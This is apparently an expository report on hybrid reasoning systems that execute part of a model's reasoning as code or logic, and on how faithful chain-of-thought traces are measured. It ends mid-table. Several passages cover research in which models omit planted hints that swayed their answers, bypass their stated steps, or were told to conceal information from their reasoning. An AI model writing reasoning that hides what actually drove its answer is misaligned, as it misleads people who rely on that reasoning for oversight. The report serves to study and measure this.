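# Hybrid reasoning designs that trade partial faithfulness for accuracy

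## Free-form reasoning, executed reasoning and what each guarantees

Large language models often answer multi-step questions better if they write out the steps first. Readers tend to take those steps as an account of how the model reached its answer, but sometimes they aren't. One response is a hybrid reasoning design, in which the model writes part of its reasoning as a computer program or logical formula and an outside program runs it. This guarantees that the result of the executed part follows from the written steps, but the model does the rest of its reasoning in ordinary language, which has no such guarantee. Designs differ in which parts of the reasoning they execute and in how much accuracy they gain from that choice.

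The written steps are usually called chain-of-thought, a term from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples, including their intermediate steps, before a question, and the model imitated the format. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models they tried. Developers have since trained models to write such steps unprompted. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as early examples. Whether prompted or trained, this is called free-form reasoning because the model writes its intermediate steps in ordinary language and no outside program runs them.

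### One word problem, worked two ways

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the alternative with a word problem about a bakery. The bakers make 200 loaves, sell 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and then a grocery store returns 6 unsold loaves. The task is to find how many loaves they have left. In the free-form version, the model adds 93 and 39 to get 132, subtracts both 132 and 6 from 200, and answers 62. The right answer is 74, because the returned loaves should be added, not subtracted.

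PAL, short for program-aided language models, changes the worked examples so that the model writes its steps as lines of Python. The examples also leave out the final answers. A solution to the bakery problem in this style would be:

```
loaves_baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

The model stops there and never writes "74". A Python interpreter runs the five lines and computes the value of the last one. These are executed steps, meaning that the interpreter produces their results, not the model. The model puts any natural-language text in comments, which the interpreter skips.

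In the bakery example, the free-form answer is wrong because the model subtracted the 6 instead of adding it. The arithmetic itself is correct (93 + 39 is 132, and 200 − 132 − 6 is 62). If the model had made the same mistake in code, the interpreter would also have computed 62, because it only does the calculation and the model still has to interpret the problem.

Running programs to do the calculations made the models of the time considerably more accurate. With Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on GSM8K of 65.6% for free-form reasoning and 72.0% for programs. They then replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Free-form accuracy fell to about 23%, while program accuracy fell only to about 61%. They also compared the free-form steps for the small-number and large-number versions of 25 questions. In 16, the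 wording was nearly identical, so the larger numbers had mostly disrupted the arithmetic rather than the plan.

At about the same time, Chen, Ma and colleagues developed program-of-thoughts, which uses the same division of labour (*Program of Thoughts Prompting*, 2022). It gained around 12% on average over free-form reasoning across eight datasets of word problems and financial questions. One of their examples requires 50 additions. If a model gets each addition right with probability 0.9, it gets all 50 right with probability 0.9^50, or about half of one percent, while a short loop gets them right every time. They also tried keeping the free-form text and having a calculator correct its equations. On GSM8K, this raised Codex's accuracy from 63.1% to 65.4%, while writing a program raised it to 71.6%.

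How much of this gain remains in stronger models depends on the problems. With GPT-4, Chen and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, for free-form reasoning (97.0%) and programs (97.4%). On FinQA, where the questions involve company accounts and large numbers, free-form reasoning scored 58.2% and programs 74.0%. So an interpreter helps less with easy sums when the model already adds well. The other reason to use one concerns what a reader can conclude from the written steps, and it applies however well the model adds.

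### Faithful and correct

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of faithfulness from interpretability research, where a faithful explanation must "accurately represent the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Stated reasoning is therefore faithful when the stated steps produced the answer. The paper contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, which is dangerous because it invites unwarranted trust.

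Correctness is separate from faithfulness. The program with the wrong sign gives a wrong answer but is perfectly faithful, since anyone who reads its last line can see where the 62 came from. A right answer also doesn't prove that the steps are right. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had ended in correct answers on GSM8K and found 48 of them sound; the other two had reached the answer by coincidence. Even the 48 sound chains are not necessarily faithful, because a model may reach the answer by some other route and write a plausible derivation next to it, a failure known as bypass.

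Free-form reasoning allows this because the model writes the steps and the answer as one continuous string, and nothing forces the answer to follow from the steps. Lyu and colleagues show a chain-of-thought output on GSM8K whose final answer, 0, appears nowhere in the steps before it. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) sketches a subtler case, in which the question is whether the product of the two smallest primes exceeds their sum. The steps give the product as 6 and the sum, 2 + 3, as 23, but the next line compares 6 with 5 and concludes "yes". The answer is right, but the written sum cannot be the one the comparison used. An interpreter given a sum of 23 would have compared 6 with 23 and returned "false".

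When Wei and colleagues had the model write its steps after the answer, accuracy fell back to about what it was with no steps, which suggests that free-form steps written first still contribute on the whole. They called a chain of thought an "interpretable window" into the model, but added that fully accounting for the computation behind an answer remained an open question. A single trace does not show whether the model used the steps in it. Researchers can find out only by experiment, for instance by altering a step and watching whether the answer changes, as in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), or by planting something that sways the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

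In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and planted six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggested answer or a clue in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. Young took the six kinds of hint from a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which found lower rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

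These percentages are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and acknowledging a planted hint is only one part of faithfulness. It is still hard to dispute that models omit what influenced their answers. Even the best of the twelve models failed to mention the hint that had changed its answer in about one case in ten, and readers can't tell from the text which cases those are.

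### Translate, then solve

Lyu and colleagues wanted a system whose reasoning was guaranteed to be faithful, rather than a measure of how often a model's reasoning is faithful. Their method, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, has two stages. In the translation stage, the model turns the question into a chain that mixes ordinary-language comments with code in a language suited to the task. In the problem-solving stage, a deterministic solver, such as a Python interpreter or a planning program, runs the code and returns the answer.

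One task is working out family relationships. Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, and Dorothy's son Vincent turns up later. The question is how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The model breaks the question into two smaller ones and writes each answer as a formal relation, first that Vincent is Dorothy's son and then that Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter. The solver has a list of rules for combining relations, including one that says a daughter's son is a grandson. It applies that rule and returns "grandson".

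The reason this gives a guarantee is short. Call the question *Q*, the comments *C*<sub>NL</sub> and the code *C*<sub>SL</sub>. The model produces both *C*<sub>NL</sub> and *C*<sub>SL</sub> from *Q*, and the answer is

*A* = solve(*C*<sub>SL</sub>).

*Q* does not appear on the right-hand side because the solver never receives the question. The question can influence the answer only through the code. This guarantees by construction that the answer follows from the code, so nobody has to test whether it does.

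The same formula includes no comparison of *C*<sub>SL</sub> with *Q*, so it doesn't guarantee that the model has translated the question correctly. If the model writes that Vincent is Dorothy's brother, the solver will reason validly from that statement, whether or not *Q* supports it. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar system for logic problems, claims faithful reasoning only if the problem is formulated correctly.

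The guarantee does not cover the comments either, because the solver does not run them. Lyu and colleagues include comments so that people who cannot program can follow the reasoning, but in their main experiments they do not enforce agreement between the comments and the code. Someone who reads only the comments may therefore get an explanation that does not match what the solver ran.

The program can also depend on facts that the model supplies. To determine whether a pear would sink in water, the model first states the densities of a pear and of water in ordinary language, then writes them into the program. The interpreter compares the two numbers but doesn't check where they came from or whether they are right.

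The guarantee does not cover why the model wrote this particular program. Lyu and colleagues state that they do not claim the translation stage is interpretable. A model could settle on an answer in its internal computation, for good reasons or bad, and then write code that produces it. The answer would still follow from the code, so the guarantee would hold, but the reader would have learned nothing about what shaped the code. A planted hint of the kind Young used could influence the model at this stage. I consider this a limit of the guarantee more than a defect of the method.

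Some systems try to check the translation. *SymDiag* (2026) has a model encode the same reasoning twice, once directly and once after restating each step in stricter wording, and treats a large divergence between the two as a sign of ambiguity or a faulty mapping. LINC, an older system described in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), generates several translations and takes a majority vote. Both methods catch slips, but they cannot catch a misreading that the model repeats in every version. A solver cannot catch it either, because it has no access to what the ordinary-language problem means.

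### Where full execution loses accuracy

Executing all the reasoning as code doesn't reduce accuracy on problems that suit it. Using Codex, Lyu and colleagues beat free-form reasoning on nine of ten datasets, with relative accuracy gains of 6.3% on word problems and 21.4% on family relationships. But they had found a workable code format for each of those tasks beforehand. A system that must execute code for every problem it receives loses accuracy in three ways.

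Some problems cannot be turned into runnable code. A Python function that detects sarcasm, for example, would have to encode the same judgement that the question asks for. Young points out that Faithful Chain-of-Thought does not extend to open-ended reasoning, where translation into symbols is not feasible. Many tasks need both judgement and computation. In one of PAL's examples, the question lists furniture, fridges and groceries and asks for the number of vegetables. The model writes a table containing two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, a cabbage and two onions, and the interpreter adds up the quantities to get 7. The interpreter executes only the addition. The model classified the cabbage as a vegetable and left out the fridge when it wrote the table.

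Requiring reasoning to run as a program may lose less than it first appears. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) finds that chain-of-thought helps mainly on mathematical and symbolic tasks, which are the most likely to be expressible as programs. So for much of what can't be run, written reasoning was adding little accuracy anyway. But a system that requires a program still loses the answer the model could have given without one.

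Other problems have a runnable form that the model fails to produce. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) mentions GPT-3.5 leaving formulas without a closing bracket. A person reading free-form text would hardly notice a missing bracket, but a solver rejects the formula and returns nothing. The execution rate is the share of problems on which the model's program or formula runs without error. Under full execution it limits accuracy, so a system whose formulas run on 80% of problems can answer at most 80% correctly.

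The remaining loss comes from formulas that run but misstate the problem. In an example from the same survey, Harry reads *Walden*, and the question is whether he gains knowledge. The translation omits two facts that any human reader would assume, that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book. Without them, the solver cannot apply a rule about people who read books, so it returns "uncertain", which is the correct result for the formula it was given. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) likewise distinguishes solving from translation. Solving a correct symbolic program is deterministic, but models still make errors in translation, and some questions do not have a unique answer.

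Designers working around these losses can handle a crash much more easily than a misstatement. A missing bracket produces an error message that the system can react to, while a formula with a missing fact produces an ordinary-looking answer. Even an answer of "uncertain" doesn't reliably indicate an error, since it is the correct answer to some logic problems.

A hybrid design can vary which problems it executes and which steps it executes within a single problem. In the first case, it can run a program for the bakery problem and let the model answer the sarcasm question in free text, so some answers carry the full guarantee and others carry none. Chen and colleagues needed the second kind of hybrid for some multiple-choice questions. In one, a program computes that two trains will meet 2.05 hours after 11 AM, and the model then converts that number to a clock time and picks the matching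 option. The guarantee covers the computation of 2.05 but not the model's conversion of it to 1:03 PM.

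## Grading the faithfulness of a trace in which only some steps are executed

In the problem about the two trains, an interpreter computed 2.05 hours and the model turned that number into 1:03 PM. The interpreter's calculation follows from the written steps, but the whole trace can't be called faithful because nothing forced the model to use the result. A mixed trace should therefore be described by how much of the answer follows from the written steps. The argument for describing faithfulness this way predates chain-of-thought prompting.

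### Faithfulness by degrees

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) surveyed how researchers tested explanations of language models. Lyu and colleagues' definition of faithfulness repeats the paper's almost word for word. Most tests treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, and explanation methods usually failed. One group would propose a way of explaining a model's decisions, another would construct a case where the explanation didn't match how the model reached its decision, and the method would then count as unfaithful.

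Jacovi and Goldberg thought it unproductive to look for a case where an explanation is unfaithful, since one nearly always exists. An explanation approximates what the model does, so it leaves something out, and for some inputs the omission will matter. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for ways to measure when an explanation is faithful enough to use.

They suggested grading faithfulness either by model and task or by input. A method might be faithful for judging whether a film review is positive, for example, but not for answering questions. Or it might be faithful for some inputs, perhaps even a single decision, without being faithful in general. Grading by input suits a system that runs a program for some problems and answers the rest in free text. The train problem needs finer grading, because the guarantee covers only some of the steps within one answer.

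The lines of code that an interpreter runs specify the computation behind its result. Only the steps that are not executed approximate the computation behind them, so those are the steps to grade.

A design isn't trustworthy just because it contains an interpreter. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that claims of being "inherently interpretable" need to be verified. Researchers had made that claim about attention, the mechanism by which a model weights the parts of its input, but later experiments cast doubt on it. For a hybrid design, much of the verification is checking what goes into the interpreter and what happens to its output. Asking people whether the reasoning looks faithful doesn't help, because they can only judge how convincing it is.

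### Three questions to ask of a mixed trace

Three questions cover most of what a reader needs to know about a mixed trace. They are this report's own synthesis.

1. Which steps did an interpreter or solver execute?
2. When the model produced an unexecuted step, did it still have the question in its input?
3. Did the interpreter or the model write the final answer?

A grader needs a record of what the interpreter received and returned to tell which steps were executed, because executed and simulated steps can look the same. A model can write Python and then write the output it expects without running the code. Chain of Code deliberately mixes execution with simulation by having the model simulate the lines that cannot run.

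The question about the model's input concerns bypass, which is possible whenever the original problem is still available as the model writes a later step. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, give this a precise form. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97, with one intermediate step per problem:

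2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

Suppose someone changes the 18 to 30 and has the model regenerate the last number. A model that reasons stepwise uses only the middle expression and answers 11, while one that skips the step goes back to the first expression and still answers 96. The unedited line is correct in both cases, so it can't be used to tell the two models apart.

Reasoning stepwise and skipping the steps would also both fit error-free training data perfectly, yet the models trained on such data learned to reason stepwise. They switched to skipping once Wang and colleagues had corrupted enough of the intermediate steps in the training data. These are tiny models on an artificial task, so we can infer little about commercial systems from the noise level at which they switched. But the experiment shows that a model with the question in its input can bypass the steps, though it doesn't always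 do so. Withholding the question from the solver, as Faithful Chain-of-Thought does, prevents this.

How the system produces the final answer matters because a correct computation is useless unless the answer comes from it. The answer follows from the code when the system prints the interpreter's output as its answer, but a model that reads the output and then writes the answer itself can misreport or ignore that output.

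### A late-delivery penalty, link by link

An invented example shows how the questions work together. A supplier delivers an €80,000 machine 12 days late. The contract sets a penalty of 0.5% of the price per day, up to 10% of the price, unless the delay was outside the supplier's control. The supplier blames a strike at the port, but its emails show that it knew about the strike before it signed. The model writes a paragraph concluding that the strike is no excuse, and then writes this program:

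```
clause_applies = True
price = 80000
days_late = 12
uncapped = price * 0.005 * days_late
cap = price * 0.10
penalty = min(uncapped, cap) if clause_applies else 0
```

The interpreter returns 4800, and the model writes that the supplier owes €4,800. The trace has five links to grade.

| Link | Produced by | Contract in the input? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the contract and emails to the written reasons | Model | Yes | No guarantee |
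| From the reasons to `clause_applies = True` | Model | Yes | No guarantee; bypass possible |
| From the contract to the figures and the formula | Model | Yes | No guarantee, but easy to check against the contract |
| From the program to 4800 | Interpreter | No | Guaranteed by construction |
| From 4800 to the final sentence | Model | Yes | No guarantee, unless the system prints the output itself |

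The partial guarantee is that the penalty is €4,800 if the clause applies and the model copied the terms correctly. This is useful, but it doesn't cover what the supplier would dispute.

Some of the unguaranteed links are harder to repair than others. A designer can fix the last one by having the program print the answer, and a reader can check the price and the rate in a minute. The link from the reasons to `True` is harder, because the model may have chosen `True` from the emails and written the paragraph to match. A researcher could test this with an intervention, rewriting the paragraph to conclude that the strike does excuse the supplier and having the model write the program again. If the model still wrote `True`, the paragraph didn't determine the value.

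### Why the share of executed steps is a poor score

The fraction of steps that an interpreter executed is a poor substitute for the table. If the paragraph, each of the six lines of code and the final sentence count as one step each, that fraction is six out of eight, or 75%. But the first line of code only stores a value the model chose, and changing it from `True` to `False` would reduce the penalty from €4,800 to nothing, with the other five lines untouched. The fraction is also easy to inflate. Computing the daily penalty on a separate line would raise it to seven out of nine without guaranteeing anything more.

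The fraction of steps executed can also understate how faithful a trace is. In a program with ten comments and three lines of code, few of the steps are executed, but if the system prints the program's output as its answer, the answer follows entirely from the code.

Studies of free-form reasoning suggest that this unevenness is normal. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each written step affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer at that point, and recorded how far its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, which tests whether the step is necessary, and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too, which tests whether the step can support the answer without them. The score for a step *s* averages the sizes of the two effects:

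TTS(*s*) = ½ ( |effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed| )

For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the average score was about 0.03, and only 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7. Larger models generally had fewer idle steps, but still many. On the MATH benchmark, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less.

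Most of these low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, which are also the steps an interpreter can most easily execute. A hybrid design could therefore execute a large share of a trace and still miss the steps that decided the answer. The comparison is loose, though, because calculations may be most of the list only because mathematical traces contain so many of them. A calculation that later code uses also affects the result, whether or not the equivalent step in free text did.

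Changing numbers is an imperfect test because a model may silently correct the altered number. Instead of editing traces, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut a trace off after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and measured how often it reached its original answer. A step's importance is the change in that proportion when the step is added. In one geometry problem, two self-checking steps had nearly the same wording, but one made no difference and the other raised the proportion from about 52% to about 94% by uncovering a sign error in one point's position.

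Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps by reading the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that noise in the measurements allowed. The free step that matters is obvious in the contract example only because the example is short and invented. In a real trace with hundreds of steps, a reader may not be able to find the one that needs checking.

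Du and colleagues report two other results relevant to bypass and to who writes the final answer. With its built-in reasoning mode on, the small model Qwen3-1.7B was already likely to answer correctly from the first step onwards in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% when the mode was off. On many problems, the model could therefore have reached the answer without the particular steps it went on to write. In its wrong solutions, the step that most often changed the outcome was the one that stated the final answer. Du and colleagues take this to mean that, with the reasoning mode off, the model often produces an unfounded wrong answer at the end instead of building up to it.

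### Testing whether a decision follows from a checklist

In the contract example, the model's program determines exactly one penalty, which is convenient for experiments. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) built a large intervention test around tasks of this kind in *Breaking the Chain*. In each task, the model first writes a structure, such as a checklist, and then a decision. A fixed function *C* computes the decision that the structure implies. If someone edits the structure, *C* gives the one decision that should follow, so nobody has to judge whether the model's response to the edit was reasonable.

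The evaluation used four tasks. In RiceChem, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false, and the grade is the number marked true. In AVeriTeC, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and the answers determine whether the claim is supported or refuted. In TabFact, it writes a query that checks a statement against a table. In CRUXEval, it lists the values of the variables as a short Python function runs, then states what the function returns.

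One RiceChem question asks why each successive electron is harder to remove from silicon. For one student's answer, Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. The experimenters changed one of the seven to false and put the edited checklist back as though the model had written it, keeping the question and the student's answer unchanged. The model generated only the text after "Final grade" and wrote 6, the grade the edited checklist implied. For another student, it had marked four items true when only two should have been, and had given a grade of 6 although its checklist implied 4. Given the corrected checklist, it changed the grade to 2.

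Somov and colleagues summarise such trials in two scores. For problem *i*, let *m* be the structure the model wrote and *y* its decision, and let *m*′ be the edited structure and *y*′ the decision the model then gives. With *N* problems,

*F*<sub>ID</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ 1[ *C*(*m*<sub>i</sub>) = *y*<sub>i</sub> ]

*F*<sub>Strong</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ 1[ *C*(*m*<sub>i</sub>) = *y*<sub>i</sub> and *C*(*m*′<sub>i</sub>) = *y*′<sub>i</sub> ]

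where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *F*<sub>ID</sub> (ID stands for "in-distribution") is the share of problems on which the model's decision agrees with its own structure. *F*<sub>Strong</sub> is the share on which the decision agrees both before and after the edit, so it can never be the higher of the two. The gap between them shows how often a model looked consistent and then failed to follow the edit.

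They tested twelve openly available models, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The table gives unweighted averages of the twelve models' results.

| Task | Structure the model writes | *F*<sub>ID</sub> | *F*<sub>Strong</sub> | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grading rubric | 0.63 | 0.46 | 18 points |
| AVeriTeC | Answers to questions about a claim | 0.70 | 0.46 | 24 points |
| TabFact | Query over a table | 0.29 | 0.22 | 7 points |
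| CRUXEval | Values of variables, line by line | 0.46 | 0.23 | 24 points |

(For the three larger gaps, Somov and colleagues give a range of 18 to 23 points, which matches their own results only if the largest model is left out.)

The small gap on TabFact makes the models look more faithful than they are. It is small mainly because their decisions seldom matched their queries even before the edit, and the edit still removed about a quarter of that agreement. Llama-3.2 3B has a gap of zero on this task because both of its scores are zero. The gap therefore means little without *F*<sub>ID</sub>.

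The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the largest gap. On CRUXEval, it scored 0.74 before the edits and 0.16 when it also had to follow them. It probably ignored the edited values, because the Python function and its input are still in the prompt and a model that is good at code can work out the result directly. On RiceChem, where the grade depends on adding up the rubric, the strongest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points. Greater ability therefore doesn't reliably make a model follow its written steps, and it may make the steps easier to do without.

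Ignoring a corrupted trace may be sensible, just as most people would correct an obvious slip in a colleague's calculation. This accounts for some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Somov and colleagues tested something close to this by telling the models that someone might have altered the structure and that they should trust it over everything else. On AVeriTeC, the strictest version of the instruction raised *F*<sub>Strong</sub> for Qwen-3 32B from 0.50 to 0.76, which suggests that part of that model's gap came from uncertainty about which source to believe. But it lowered the score for Qwen-3 8B on the same task from 0.31 to 0.21 and left that model at 0.30 on CRUXEval.

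Models also followed edits that introduced an error into a correct structure more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. This makes editing less useful to a teacher or doctor who wants to fix a model's mistake.

### Handing the last step to a tool

In a second experiment, eight of the models still wrote the structure but then passed it to a tool that computed *C*, and the tool's output counted as the decision. In terms of the three questions, the last step was now executed and the model no longer wrote the final answer. The original problem was still in the model's input.

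The gap fell below 0.03 for most combinations of model and task. The exceptions were among small models. On RiceChem, Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 0.26 and Falcon-3 3B a gap of 0.18, apparently because they had trouble copying the rubric into the format the tool required. The smallest Llama model failed on CRUXEval.

Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from the difficulty of computing *C* without help, although for CRUXEval they attribute the gap to bypass. The tool experiment can't really distinguish between these explanations, because the tool removes both causes. A model that hands over its checklist doesn't have to add it up and can't write a different total. The near-zero gap does show that these models can usually copy a structure accurately, even one that someone has edited. That may be enough for a designer, since copying is all the model has to do when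 a tool computes the result.

Compared with letting the model write its own decision, using the tool lowered average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact, from 0.59 to 0.50 on AVeriTeC and from 0.40 to 0.30 on CRUXEval, but barely changed it on RiceChem. The tool returns a wrong verdict when the model's query is wrong, but a model that ignores its own wrong query may still reach the right verdict, so some of the bypassing that the tool prevented had been correcting answers. Writing the structure could also lower accuracy by itself. On AVeriTeC, the models averaged 0.82 when they gave a verdict without a checklist.

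Training the models to follow edited structures gave mixed results. Somov and colleagues fine-tuned two models on pairs of responses, teaching them to prefer the one that followed the edit over the one that kept the original answer. For Qwen-3 8B, *F*<sub>Strong</sub> on RiceChem rose from 0.52 to 0.73. On AVeriTeC, the same model's accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92 and its self-consistency (*F*<sub>ID</sub>) from 0.72 to 0.93, but its *F*<sub>Strong</sub> fell from 0.31 to 0.29, so accuracy and self-consistency can improve even when the model gets no better at following edits.

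The findings come from twelve open models, none of them a leading system of 2026, and the experimenters switched off the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen 3 models. A model that reasons at length before committing to an answer might respond to edits differently. The tests also start from a finished checklist, so they measure whether the decision follows from it but not how the model derived it from the question. In the contract example, they would test the link from `clause_applies` to the penalty but not the link from the emails to `clause_applies`. A model could decide that a claim is false, fill in the checklist to match, pass it faithfully to the tool, and still get a perfect score.

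### Scores for steps and scores for answers

Other measures from 2026 look at more of the trace. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) score the final answer separately from the trace as a whole. A capable language model first maps which earlier steps logically support each later one. The method then estimates how strongly the studied model relied on those supporting steps, and on other earlier text, when it wrote the later step. Unfaithfulness is the share of this total reliance that went to the other text.

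To test whether the scores respond to hidden influences, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B private information and told it not to mention this in its reasoning. When the information was the final answer, the answer's unfaithfulness on Omni-MATH-2, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 2.9% to 6.2%, while the whole trace's unfaithfulness stayed at about 19.6%. When the information was a list of intermediate goals, the whole trace's unfaithfulness on a set of multi-step factual questions rose from 26.0% to 32.8%, while the answer's rose only from 5.5% to 6.1%. A single average over the trace would have missed the hidden answer, and it would also miss one freely chosen input in a long program.

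These scores don't detect bypass. They divide up the model's reliance on earlier steps, and the question is always provided. A model that took its answer straight from the question would rely very little on the steps, so the share would be a ratio of two very small numbers.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) addresses bypass directly. It compares the drop in the model's result after an intervention on the written reasoning with the drop after a control intervention. Leaving aside some safeguards against very small numbers, the index is

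(drop for reasoning − drop for control) / (drop for reasoning + drop for control)

with negative values set to zero, and bypass is 1 minus the index. Drops of 0.6 and 0.2, for instance, give an index of 0.5 and a bypass score of 0.5. When both drops are tiny, *Bypassing the Rationale* sets the index to zero, which makes bypass equal to 1. The highest possible bypass score can therefore mean only that the intervention had too little effect to measure.

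Some scores called faithfulness measure something else. *GRACE* (2026) labels individual steps in reasoning about a supplied text, and counts a step as faithful roughly when the text supports it. This is closer to validity, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats as a separate target from faithfulness. In *GRACE*, 49.5% of traces with at least one unsupported step still reached the correct answer. Some of those models may have bypassed the unsupported step, and others may have used it and reached the right answer by luck, but labels of this kind don't show which happened.

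## Falling back to free-form reasoning when a solver or parser fails

The simplest hybrid design returns the result of the model's formula or program if it runs, and otherwise falls back to having the model answer in free text. Only answers from the solver or interpreter carry the faithfulness guarantee, so readers need to know how many there are.

### From problem to answer in Logic-LM

*Logic-LM* is an early system of this kind. Pan and colleagues tested it on five sets of logic problems and chose a formal language and a solver for each set in advance. For FOLIO, a set of expert-written problems in natural wording, they used the theorem prover Prover9.

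In one FOLIO problem, Karen binge-watches any Netflix show that is popular, and she downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. *Black Mirror* is a Netflix show, and she doesn't download it. The question is whether *Black Mirror* is popular. GPT-4 translated the relevant sentences as:

```
∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x) → BingeWatch(karen, x))
∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x) ↔ Download(karen, x))
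NetflixShow(blackMirror) ∧ ¬Download(karen, blackMirror)
```

The top line means that for every *x*, if *x* is a popular Netflix show, then Karen binge-watches *x*. The statement to test is `Popular(blackMirror)`. Karen doesn't download Black Mirror, so she doesn't binge-watch it, so it can't be popular. The solver returns this result, and a component called the result interpreter matches it to the option "False".

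A fixed rule is enough to match some solver results to an answer. Others need more interpretation, such as turning "convertible: 1" into "the convertible is the oldest", and Logic-LM can use a language model for these. That interpretation is not guaranteed to be correct, even though a solver did the reasoning.

Sometimes the formula doesn't run. In another problem, GPT-4 wrote `Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9` without specifying, as the logic's grammar requires, whether *y* stands for some value or for every value. Logic-LM can then send the model its faulty formula, the solver's error message and examples of common mistakes with corrections. The model rewrites the formula, and the cycle repeats until the formula runs or the system reaches a limit on attempts. If there is still no result, the model answers by chain-of-thought.

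Repairing a failed formula keeps the guarantee, because the solver still produces the answer by running the repaired version. However, the model could make the formula run by deleting the condition that caused the error, so a reader should compare the final version with the problem. The guarantee is lost when the system falls back to free-form reasoning, because the failed formula doesn't explain the resulting answer.

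### How many correct answers come from the solver

Pan and colleagues' main results use the fallback without repair. They also report how often formulas ran and how often the formulas that ran gave the right answer, which is enough to work out how the fallback did. Let *e* be the execution rate, *s* the accuracy when a formula runs and *f* the accuracy of the fallback. The accuracy of the whole system is

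*A* = *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The hardest of the five sets is AR-LSAT, which contains 230 analytical-reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, with five options each. GPT-4's formulas ran on only 75 questions (32.6%), and 45 of those answers were right (60.0%). The whole system scored 43.04%, or 99 correct answers, so the fallback got 54 of the remaining 155 questions right, which puts *f* at about 35%.

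The table gives the same calculation for FOLIO. Rows marked "arithmetic" are derived from the published figures.

| GPT-4 without repair | AR-LSAT | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas that ran | 32.6% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy when the formula ran | 60.0% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy of the whole system | 43.04% | 78.92% |
| Accuracy of chain-of-thought alone | 35.06% | 70.58% |
| Accuracy of the fallback (arithmetic) | 35% | 73% |
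| Accuracy if failures counted as wrong (arithmetic) | 19.6% | 64% |
| Share of correct answers from the solver (arithmetic) | 45% | 81% |

Without its fallback, Logic-LM would have scored about 20% on AR-LSAT, which is what random guessing gets on five options. The fallback more than doubled that score but was no better than ordinary chain-of-thought. The solver answered a third of the questions, and the whole eight-point gain over chain-of-thought came from those. If the fallback gave the same answers as the chain-of-thought baseline, free-form reasoning got only about 36% of those questions right, compared with the solver's 60%.

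More than half of the solver-based system's correct answers on AR-LSAT therefore did not come from the solver and lack its guarantee.

*Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025) describes the fallback as a random guess, unlike the original account. At least for these GPT-4 results, the original account fits better, because guessing would have been right only about 20% of the time on AR-LSAT and 33% on FOLIO, which has three options.

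### What repair changed

Pan and colleagues then turned on repair, which raised the execution rate by about five percentage points on average across the five datasets and two models. Most of the increase was on the harder problems, since nearly all the formulas for the easier ones already ran without repair.

| Model and dataset | Formulas that ran, before and after repair | Accuracy when they ran, before and after |
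|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ProofWriter | 87.3% → 95.6% | 73.6% → 74.1% |
| GPT-3.5, FOLIO | 66.7% → 84.3% | 61.8% → 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5, AR-LSAT | 11.3% → 21.8% | 57.7% → 60.3% |
| GPT-4, FOLIO | 79.9% → 85.8% | 80.4% → 79.9% |
| GPT-4, AR-LSAT | 32.6% → 39.8% | 60.0% → 58.8% |

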